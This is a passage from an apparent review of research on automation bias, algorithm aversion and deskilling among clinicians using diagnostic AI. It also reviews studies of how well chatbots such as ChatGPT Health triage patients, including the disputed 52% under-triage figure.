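Time pressure makes an AI's suggested diagnosis harder to set aside. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that people can hold only about four items in mind at once and that their attention declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. A tired doctor with a full waiting room has little capacity to work out alternatives to a diagnosis that already looks reasonable.

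Checking also takes time, and it seems less worthwhile as the software improves. Suppose a careful second look at a scan takes three minutes. If the software is wrong on 30 of every 100 scans, a radiologist who rechecks all of them spends 300 minutes and can find 30 errors, or one every ten minutes. If it is wrong on only two, the radiologist can find at most two errors in the same time, or one every two and a half hours. Few radiologists would keep rechecking every scan for so few errors, although each missed error harms the patient as much as before.

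Sánchez suggests that a box around a suspected tumour is easy to check because the radiologist only has to look inside it, while checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. Even if he is right, the box makes only flagged findings easier to check, and the radiologist still has to search the whole image for tumours the software missed.

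Physicians also defer to wrong advice when they think it comes from a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice when unsure.

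### Following wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment on errors of commission is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The researchers made the first ten correct to build trust. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

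| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The table compares results with right and wrong suggestions, but the radiologists did not read the images without AI. Right suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column, so the harm from wrong suggestions, compared with using no AI, could be smaller than the difference between the two conditions.

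A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) in brain scans from 20 cases, once with AI and once without. When the AI falsely flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

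The most experienced readers in this study resisted false flags, but very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment often followed wrong suggestions. This may be because an aneurysm flag points to a specific vessel, which an expert can inspect and dismiss, while a BI-RADS category is an overall judgement with no single spot to check. But judging by the figures, each group had only three readers, so the difference could also be due to the individuals.

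Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians with written cases and AI predictions that were deliberately biased, or systematically wrong. Accuracy fell from 73% without AI to 61.7% with the biased predictions, and explanations barely helped. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites this drop of 11.3 percentage points as evidence that uncritically accepting AI output can compromise clinical judgement. The drop is much smaller than the gap in the mammography experiment, perhaps partly because it compares biased advice with no advice.

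A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether LLMs mislead doctors who know about the models' weaknesses. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described the design in a protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, and the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

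Half of the physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. The errors were subtle, but the researchers meant them to be recognisable to a trained doctor. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

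Three physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the answers for the quality of the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

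The averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because the second group still received good advice on three of the six cases. If the errors had no effect on those three, the drop on the other three was about 28 points. The trial provides good evidence that wrong advice still affected doctors after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether training reduced the effect, because every participant had been trained.

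### Missing what the software did not flag

Errors of omission are harder for clinicians to guard against because nothing on the screen makes them look again. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

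Each reader examined the same cases with and without AI, so the researchers could compare the two directly. Eye tracking also showed that the AI changed where readers looked only when its prompts were wrong. But the study had ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see. The study is good evidence that a missing flag can influence an expert, but weak evidence of how many cancers a screening programme would miss for that reason.

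AI can also make radiologists more confident without their re-examining the image. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, the reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI drawing attention to something they had overlooked and their trusting it more than their own judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. If a resident and the AI both miss a tumour, the resident may therefore become more confident that the patient is healthy.

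### From the experiment to the hospital

A clinician who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same mistake without it, because some cases mislead both doctors and software. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to measure the influence of AI suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to each one and generated possible diagnoses, but the doctors saw them in only about half of the consultations.

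When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. Roughly two thirds of the matches with visible suggestions might therefore have occurred anyway, but without the hidden suggestions for comparison, researchers would have attributed all of them to the software. The difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant, so the results are compatible with either no automation bias or a large effect.

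The number of errors in an experiment also affects its conclusions. If the share of wrong advice is e, right advice raises clinicians' accuracy by g percentage points, and wrong advice lowers it by h points, then

change in accuracy = (1 − e) × g − e × h

Suppose that right advice raises clinicians' accuracy by 5 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 40. In an experiment where 30% of the advice is wrong, accuracy falls by 8.5 points. With a product that is wrong 3% of the time, the same clinicians gain about 3.7 points. The AI helps as long as its error rate is below g / (g + h), where g is the gain from right advice and h is the loss from wrong advice. In this example, that threshold is about 11%. An experiment with an inflated error rate can therefore make a useful product look harmful, even if it measures clinicians' reactions perfectly.

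One also can't simply put a hospital's real error rate into the formula, because g and h may depend on how often the software fails. Participants who notice several mistakes in an hour may become suspicious, while a radiologist who has seen none for months may stop checking. In that case, an experiment would underestimate the harm of each error. On the other hand, radiologists may be more careful at work than in an experiment, where they know that no patient will suffer and can't discuss a puzzling image with a colleague. Simulated studies can show that clinicians are susceptible to wrong advice, and they can compare interfaces or levels of experience, but they do not estimate how many patients automation bias harms.

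Sánchez points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40, or 30%, is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, but LLMs can be wrong this often on difficult diagnoses. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), Yu, Chen and colleagues gave seven models the admission records of 158 patients with rare blood diseases. Even the best model, o1-preview, left the correct disease off its list of ten possibilities in about 30% of cases.

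Yu and colleagues then tested 28 physicians on five of these cases each, using output from ChatGPT-o1 with no planted errors. Each physician made a diagnosis alone, revised it after seeing the model's ten suggestions, and revised it again after reading the model's reasoning. The model significantly improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists. When its list omitted the correct disease, the physicians' diagnoses often failed to improve and sometimes got worse. A list without the right answer would not be expected to help, but the diagnoses that got worse are evidence that the model's ordinary mistakes can cause harm.

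### Ignoring good advice

A wrong suggestion can mislead a doctor only if the doctor uses it, and doctors often make little use of good ones. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine to diagnose complex written cases with their usual reference sources, or with those sources plus GPT-4. Specialists who did not know which group a physician was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while physicians with access to it scored 76%.

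Physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The result rules out a large average benefit in this setting but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians with only their usual sources, though with six cases the interval ran from 2 to 30 points. Access to GPT-4 did not slow the physicians down, as Toma and Yusupov report 519 seconds per case with it and 565 without.

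It is unclear why the physicians gained so little. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test these explanations. Better prompts would help with the first, but doctors who reject a correct diagnosis need a different remedy.

Psychologists call the tendency to reject advice from algorithms "algorithm aversion". Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the topic have found it, even when researchers told people that the algorithm was more accurate, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Experts in the mammography experiment followed bad advice, but the same person can both reject good advice and follow bad advice. If a doctor accepts 80% of a system's suggestions regardless of whether they are right, and the system is right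 in 90 of 100 cases, the doctor will reject 18 good suggestions and accept 8 bad ones. With more trust in the system, the doctor would reject fewer good suggestions but accept more bad ones, and less trust would have the opposite effect. To reduce both errors, the doctor would have to get better at telling good advice from bad.

Beginners may be unable to tell good AI advice from bad. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students were more accurate when they used a chatbot but could not reliably tell when it had helped them and when it had misled them.

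### Later trials with training and new interfaces

Trials since Goh's have found larger benefits, under different conditions. In the simulated consultations in Spain, doctors included the correct diagnosis in their final three in 74.6% of cases with the AI assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6). Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. It displayed possible diagnoses and suggested questions while the doctor was still talking to the patient, so doctors didn't have to stop to write a prompt.

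This gain is not comparable with the 2 points in Goh's trial, because Cusacovich and colleagues barred the doctors from using outside references, while Goh's physicians had their usual ones. The Spanish doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 57.0% of cases with the assistant and 47.8% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. One of the study's listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant.

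Training may also increase the benefit of AI. Cusacovich and colleagues conclude from recent evidence that gains may depend on structured training or collaborative workflows rather than on access alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* randomised 60 licensed physicians who had all received AI training, so it measures the model's value to trained doctors. Measuring the value of the training itself would require an untrained group.

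*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a sequel to the trial with planted errors, tested a warning display. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks. For each case, this group saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, both based on the average judgement of three LLMs from different families. The group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (1.4 to 13.9).

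The display showed physicians where a check was most likely to find an error, which directly reduces the effort of checking. However, the trial probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and other LLMs were not especially likely to make the same ones. When a model makes a natural mistake, for example because a scan has a misleading feature, models trained on similar data may make the same mistake and give it a green light. A test with ChatGPT's natural errors would show how much of the gain remains. Changing the order of work, such as asking for the doctor's own diagnosis before showing the AI's, raises further questions about how hospitals should organise oversight.

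### Whether explanations help

Evidence is mixed on whether explaining how the AI reached its answer helps clinicians tell good advice from bad, partly because researchers use "explanation" for quite different things. The term can refer to a heat map highlighting the pixels that most influenced an image detector's result, or to reasons that an LLM writes out in words.

Spitzer and colleagues tested written explanations on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possibilities with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

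| Output shown | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors, while the list may have narrowed their thinking to the five conditions on it.

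The comparison with the list supports this conclusion, but the comparison with the bare diagnosis does not. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with no explanation. GPT-4 also solved one more case when it reasoned step by step, so radiologists who saw its reasoning received slightly better advice. Step-by-step reasoning kept its lead in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was right. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, with radiologists scoring 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list. As the researchers point out, that analysis left out the cases in which the format mattered most, so it doesn't refute the main result. Still, the study provides stronger evidence that step-by-step output improves diagnostic accuracy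 than that it helps doctors catch errors.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of skin disease, found that the same kind of explanation affects experts and laypeople differently. The study included two experiments with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians, and *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, explanations written by an LLM had the largest effects on laypeople, raising their accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowering it by about 21% when the AI was wrong.

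If both figures are percentage points from the same baseline, the earlier formula gives a break-even error rate of 13 / (13 + 21), or 38%. The explanations would therefore raise laypeople's average accuracy with almost any AI good enough to use. But average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even though dismissing a melanoma can be fatal and worrying about a harmless mole only wastes an afternoon at the doctor's.

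The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students, who have some medical knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Xu thinks experts test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as another reason to believe the answer. He told MIT IMES that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

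These physicians held steady, but in the Pakistan trial, AI-trained physicians did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The tasks differed: these physicians looked at pictures of skin, while those in Pakistan worked on complex written cases with subtle errors designed to mislead. A family doctor who has seen thousands of rashes can also check the AI's claim about "irregular borders" against the picture, but may lack the knowledge to check a claim about what an unusual blood result means. Expertise probably protects clinicians on familiar problems, where they least need advice.

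Even the experienced physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion, particularly if an LLM explanation came with it. This suggests that doctors should commit to a diagnosis first. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research on earlier decision-support systems in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis and made little difference afterwards. Both findings would make sense if early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. The better order would then depend on how often the software is right compared with the doctor, and on which mistakes would do the most harm.

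Explanations also may not describe how the software reached its answer. Sánchez notes that heat maps and similar methods are approximations computed after the prediction. Small changes to the input can alter them, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM's written reasoning can be unfaithful too. A clinician can still check what such an explanation says about the patient if its claims are specific. A radiologist can check "the left middle cerebral artery is blocked" by looking at that vessel, whereas "the overall pattern is consistent with stroke" sounds just as reasonable but includes no specific finding to check.

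### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on software every day may also get worse at working without it. Toma and Yusupov argue that when software takes over routine cases, doctors see only the hardest ones and lose their expertise for lack of everyday practice. This is plausible, but Sánchez's review found only one study that measured it directly.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called adenomas, some of which would turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights suspected growths on the video. The researchers compared non-AI colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

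The 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after statistical adjustment for other differences.

Sánchez mainly objects that the study was not randomised. Detection rates can change over time for other reasons, including the season and the mix of patients. Selection could also have biased the comparison, because once the centres had AI, they used it for only some colonoscopies. If staff tended to use it for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, fewer of the remaining patients would have had them, and the unassisted detection rate would have fallen even if clinicians' skill had not changed. Adjustment can correct only for differences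 that the researchers recorded.

The study also doesn't show why performance fell. The endoscopists may have lost some of their ability to recognise adenomas, or they may have searched less carefully because they were used to being prompted. The remedies would differ, since a lost ability takes practice to rebuild, while a lapse in attention might pass within days of working without the software. Three months is also too short to tell whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse.

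AI could still be a good choice for colonoscopy even if it does reduce doctors' skill. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The two studies were in different hospitals, so one can't simply subtract the Polish loss from this gain, but patients whose doctor always has the software could still benefit overall. The loss would affect patients examined when the system is down or in a clinic without it. It could be worse among doctors who train with AI from the start and never learn to search without it, whom the Polish study did not include. A stronger test would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them examine comparable patients unaided.

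## Patients who ask chatbots for a diagnosis

A clinician who gets wrong advice from software can still examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague, but a patient at home with a chatbot can do none of these and must also decide what to report. Doctors ask about symptoms that patients would not think to mention, though problems in the consultation still contribute to many missed diagnoses.

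Patients are also poorly placed to judge the reply. In the skin-disease experiments by Xu and colleagues, wrong advice with a written explanation misled laypeople but not physicians. A patient reassured by a wrong reply may not see a doctor who could correct it.

For this reason, researchers often test chatbots on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, can delay life-saving treatment. Over-triage, which means advising more urgent care than needed, mostly wastes time and money.

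### How many people ask

More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026). One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or over 200 million people, asks about healthcare in a given week. These are the company's own counts and cover every kind of healthcare question, so fewer people are probably looking for a diagnosis.

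AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) cites an estimate that one in six US adults asks chatbots about health at least once a month. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one in four people use them for health information.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of how well chatbots help the public, a randomised trial of 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The researchers asked participants to imagine having the symptoms at home, then to say what might be wrong and what they would do. They randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source, and most of the control group used a search engine.

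The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and their output included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models named one in at most 34.5%. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* adds two figures that help show where the gap arises.

| | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model at some point in its conversation with a participant | 65% to 73% |
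| Participant's final answer, with a chatbot | at most 34.5% |
| Participant's final answer, without a chatbot | 47% |

Between 22 and 30 percentage points of the drop occurred because the model did not name the condition when a participant described the case. One participant reported severe stomach pains without saying where they were or how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion when the correct answer was gallstones. At least another 30 points were lost because participants left a relevant condition out of their final answer after the model had named it. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* explains that participants did not always notice the diagnosis or remember it when they summed up. The chatbots also mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and participants struggled to tell them apart.

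News coverage focused on the information users left out. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that user error appeared to explain about half of the mistakes. It also cites OpenAI data showing that current ChatGPT models are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the trial. Follow-up questions should help users supply missing symptoms, but they will not help a user who overlooks the right diagnosis in the reply.

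The advice also depended on how participants worded their symptoms. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described a "terrible headache" and got a suggestion of migraine and advice to rest in a dark room. The other wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and got advice to go to the emergency room. Sudden onset is an important warning sign that a doctor would also react to, but a doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache began.

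Chatbot users did no better or worse on average than the control group at choosing what to do, and all groups chose correctly about 43% of the time. This was partly because the models themselves picked the right action in only 56.3% of cases, even with the full scenario. Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off without chatbots. Their results support this for naming the condition, where Digital Health Insights reports that the control group had 1.76 times the odds of success, but not for choosing what to do, which matters more to a patient's safety.

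Participants in the trial were acting out someone else's illness, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or read the reply more carefully. Ute Schmid, a computer scientist quoted by heise online, calls the comparison with the models "alone" somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote the prompts for that test. The 94.9% is therefore best read as what the models could do with complete information. The models date from 2024, and OpenAI has since retired the one it supplied. Newer models are more accurate, but better medical knowledge alone would not recover much of the loss in naming conditions, because a lack of knowledge caused little of it.

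### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

OpenAI announced a dedicated health feature on 7 January 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). The feature can draw on a user's medical records and fitness apps, but OpenAI states that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes its expansion in July from a limited number of users to adults across the US. Forty million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) wrongly describes them as users of this feature.

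Two days after the announcement, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, describe 30 clinical scenarios, each written once with symptoms and history only and once with measurements such as laboratory results. They ran each of the resulting 60 vignettes in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message included a remark such as a friend's reassurance, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. This produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

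- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: book an appointment for some time in the next few weeks
- C: get medical attention in one to two days
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately

Three physicians had assigned the correct letters using clinical guidelines. Half of the vignettes had one correct letter, and half had two acceptable ones. On the vignettes with one correct letter, ChatGPT Health was right 93% of the time for B and 77% for C, but only 35% for A and 48% for D. It under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%), and this figure made the headlines.

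The 64 responses came from only four vignettes about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In some of these, the model's response identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

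In a supplementary test, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It directed the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling both sets of responses gives 33 errors in 192, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general, because both depend on the few conditions the researchers chose.

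### OpenAI's reply and an independent one

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, a company spokesperson said that people are meant to add context through follow-up questions. The study's prompt ruled this out by limiting the model to the information in the message and requiring it to pick a letter even if it would normally ask something first.

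Ramaswamy and colleagues answer that a tool that fails with clean clinical information is unlikely to do better with the incomplete accounts that real patients give. The Oxford trial gives this some support, but the emergency data from Ramaswamy and colleagues' own study do not. ChatGPT Health under-triaged ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 responses when it had laboratory results and in none of 16 when it had only symptoms. Reassuring measurements seem to have lowered the urgency it assigned.

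Researchers in Australia raised a more detailed challenge in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). They ran the 60 published vignettes through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using both the original prompt and a version rewritten in a patient's own words. Some of the rewritten messages asked for a single letter, while others let the model reply freely, and two LLMs converted each free reply into a letter. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region, so the first column of this table comes from the Mount Sinai data.

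| Responses under-triaged | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, one letter | Six models, patient's words, free reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with laboratory results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 |
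| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 21% | 50% |

Where the last column gives two numbers, the two LLM judges disagreed. The six models saw only the basic version of each vignette, not the 16 variations. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of four basic versions, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider 25% the fair figure to compare with their own. But one response per vignette is very little evidence.

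The 50% in the last column does not clearly confirm the original result, because every one of those free replies was scored as C even though the advice was usually more urgent than C implies. For ketoacidosis with symptoms only, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scale has no letter for "today", and the judges were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of free replies made the advice to seek more urgent care conditional on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient.

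In an earlier version of the Australian paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues claimed that natural conversation improves the models' triage. They based this on a smaller experiment with scenarios they had generated themselves. In one asthma case from that experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could reply freely. On the original 60 vignettes, however, free replies to the patient-style messages were slightly less accurate than letter answers to the original prompt (78.7% against 81.8%). The team now says the claim does not hold in general.

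### What survives of each side

The reply shows that a single test format can't support a figure such as "52% of emergencies". The same six models scored from 17% to 50% on the same four cases, depending on how the researchers asked the question and graded the answer. Some of the difference may come from the advice itself, since the models wrote new responses for each format, but a result that varies this much is not a reliable estimate of how a chatbot behaves with patients.

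The format does not explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors, though. With the original prompt, the six other models always recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient whose case included measurements, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16 responses. If being forced to answer with a letter were the only cause, the other models should have failed too. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that ChatGPT Health ran on a small model, gpt-5-mini, which may account for some of the gap. OpenAI can change the model at any time, so the result describes the product as it was in January 2026.

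Asthma with symptoms only is harder to settle because the doctors disagree about the right answer. The three Mount Sinai physicians called it an emergency. A physician who checked a sample of 23 replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed and rated 20 of them as safe. This leaves open whether recommending same-day care is a mistake, although one physician's opinion of a small sample does not overturn a judgement based on guidelines.

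The two camps also make different assumptions about the patient. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" is good advice for someone who owns a test kit, reads to the end and acts on the result. Even when a correct diagnosis came up in the conversation, the Oxford participants often left it out of their final answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test in which researchers script the patient's answers to the model's questions in advance, so that they can score the advice at the end of the conversation.

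Other findings from Mount Sinai do not depend on the 52%. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis-line banner when a user mentions suicidal thoughts, but it did so in only 4 of 14 vignettes about such thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and in none when the message also contained normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk. The forced letter is unlikely to be the cause, because it was the same in both versions. The researchers' claim that the banner appeared more reliably for patients at lower risk is weaker, because it rests mostly on a single scenario.

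Over-triage was also common. Without measurements, which most people at home don't have, ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor's visit in 95% of the responses where staying at home would have been enough. It did not send any of these patients to the emergency department.

A friend's reassurance had a modest effect. In vignettes with two acceptable recommendations, remarks by friends or family raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. Only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 changes that followed a remark stayed within the acceptable range.

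### Later tests

Newer models still under-triage, though the rates vary widely between products. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on respiratory questions. Out of 50 high-risk questions each, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. ChatGPT-5.5's rate is far below ChatGPT Health's 28 in 32 on asthma, but the questions and scoring differed, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

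*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 cases in which a chatbot under-triaged a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23, as they did in nearly all their other answers, so a patient could not have used the rating to spot the errors.

These tests use a single message. *SIM-UT* (2026) instead uses simulated patients who speak several languages and sometimes behave awkwardly, over more than 5,000 conversational turns. This comes closer to real use, but Bean and colleagues also tested chatbots with simulated patients, and the results did not predict how the chatbots would fail with real people. Blackburn (2025) reports in *Bot-ched advice* that the chatbots did far better with a simulated patient than with a human one.

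OpenAI's own evidence for ChatGPT Health comes from doctors' reviews of its answers. *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that more than 260 physicians assessed over 600,000 of the model's outputs over two years, and that their comments changed when the model advises seeing a doctor. According to the article, OpenAI has published no data on what happened to patients after they used the product.

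### ECRI's warning and the evidence of benefit

ECRI, a nonprofit patient-safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026. The ranking covers use by clinicians as well as patients. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* lists ECRI's reasons: chatbots have confidently suggested wrong diagnoses, invented body parts, recommended dangerous products or procedures, advised unnecessary tests and reinforced stereotypes that can worsen health inequalities. The listed reasons do not include a count of people harmed.

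Chatbots can also repeat falsehoods that a patient has picked up elsewhere. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a study in which the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated medical claims as true, and the worst accepted more than half. Developers have since updated many of those models.

There is less evidence that chatbots help patients than that patients use them. Correct AI advice helped laypeople in the skin-disease experiments. The Oxford trial found that chatbots had no advantage over the sources people already use, but no group had to decide without help, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot is better than nothing for someone who has no doctor nearby or would not have looked anything up. Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher on the Mount Sinai study, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited.

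His team recommends that anyone with chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental state seek medical care directly instead of relying on a chatbot, and that anyone with thoughts of self-harm contact a crisis line or go to an emergency department. Shortness of breath belongs on the list even though ChatGPT Health recognised every case of stroke and anaphylaxis in the study, because a patient with worsening asthma cannot know in advance which emergencies the chatbot will miss. The team does not advise people to give up health chatbots.

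## How a diagnostic tool should be validated

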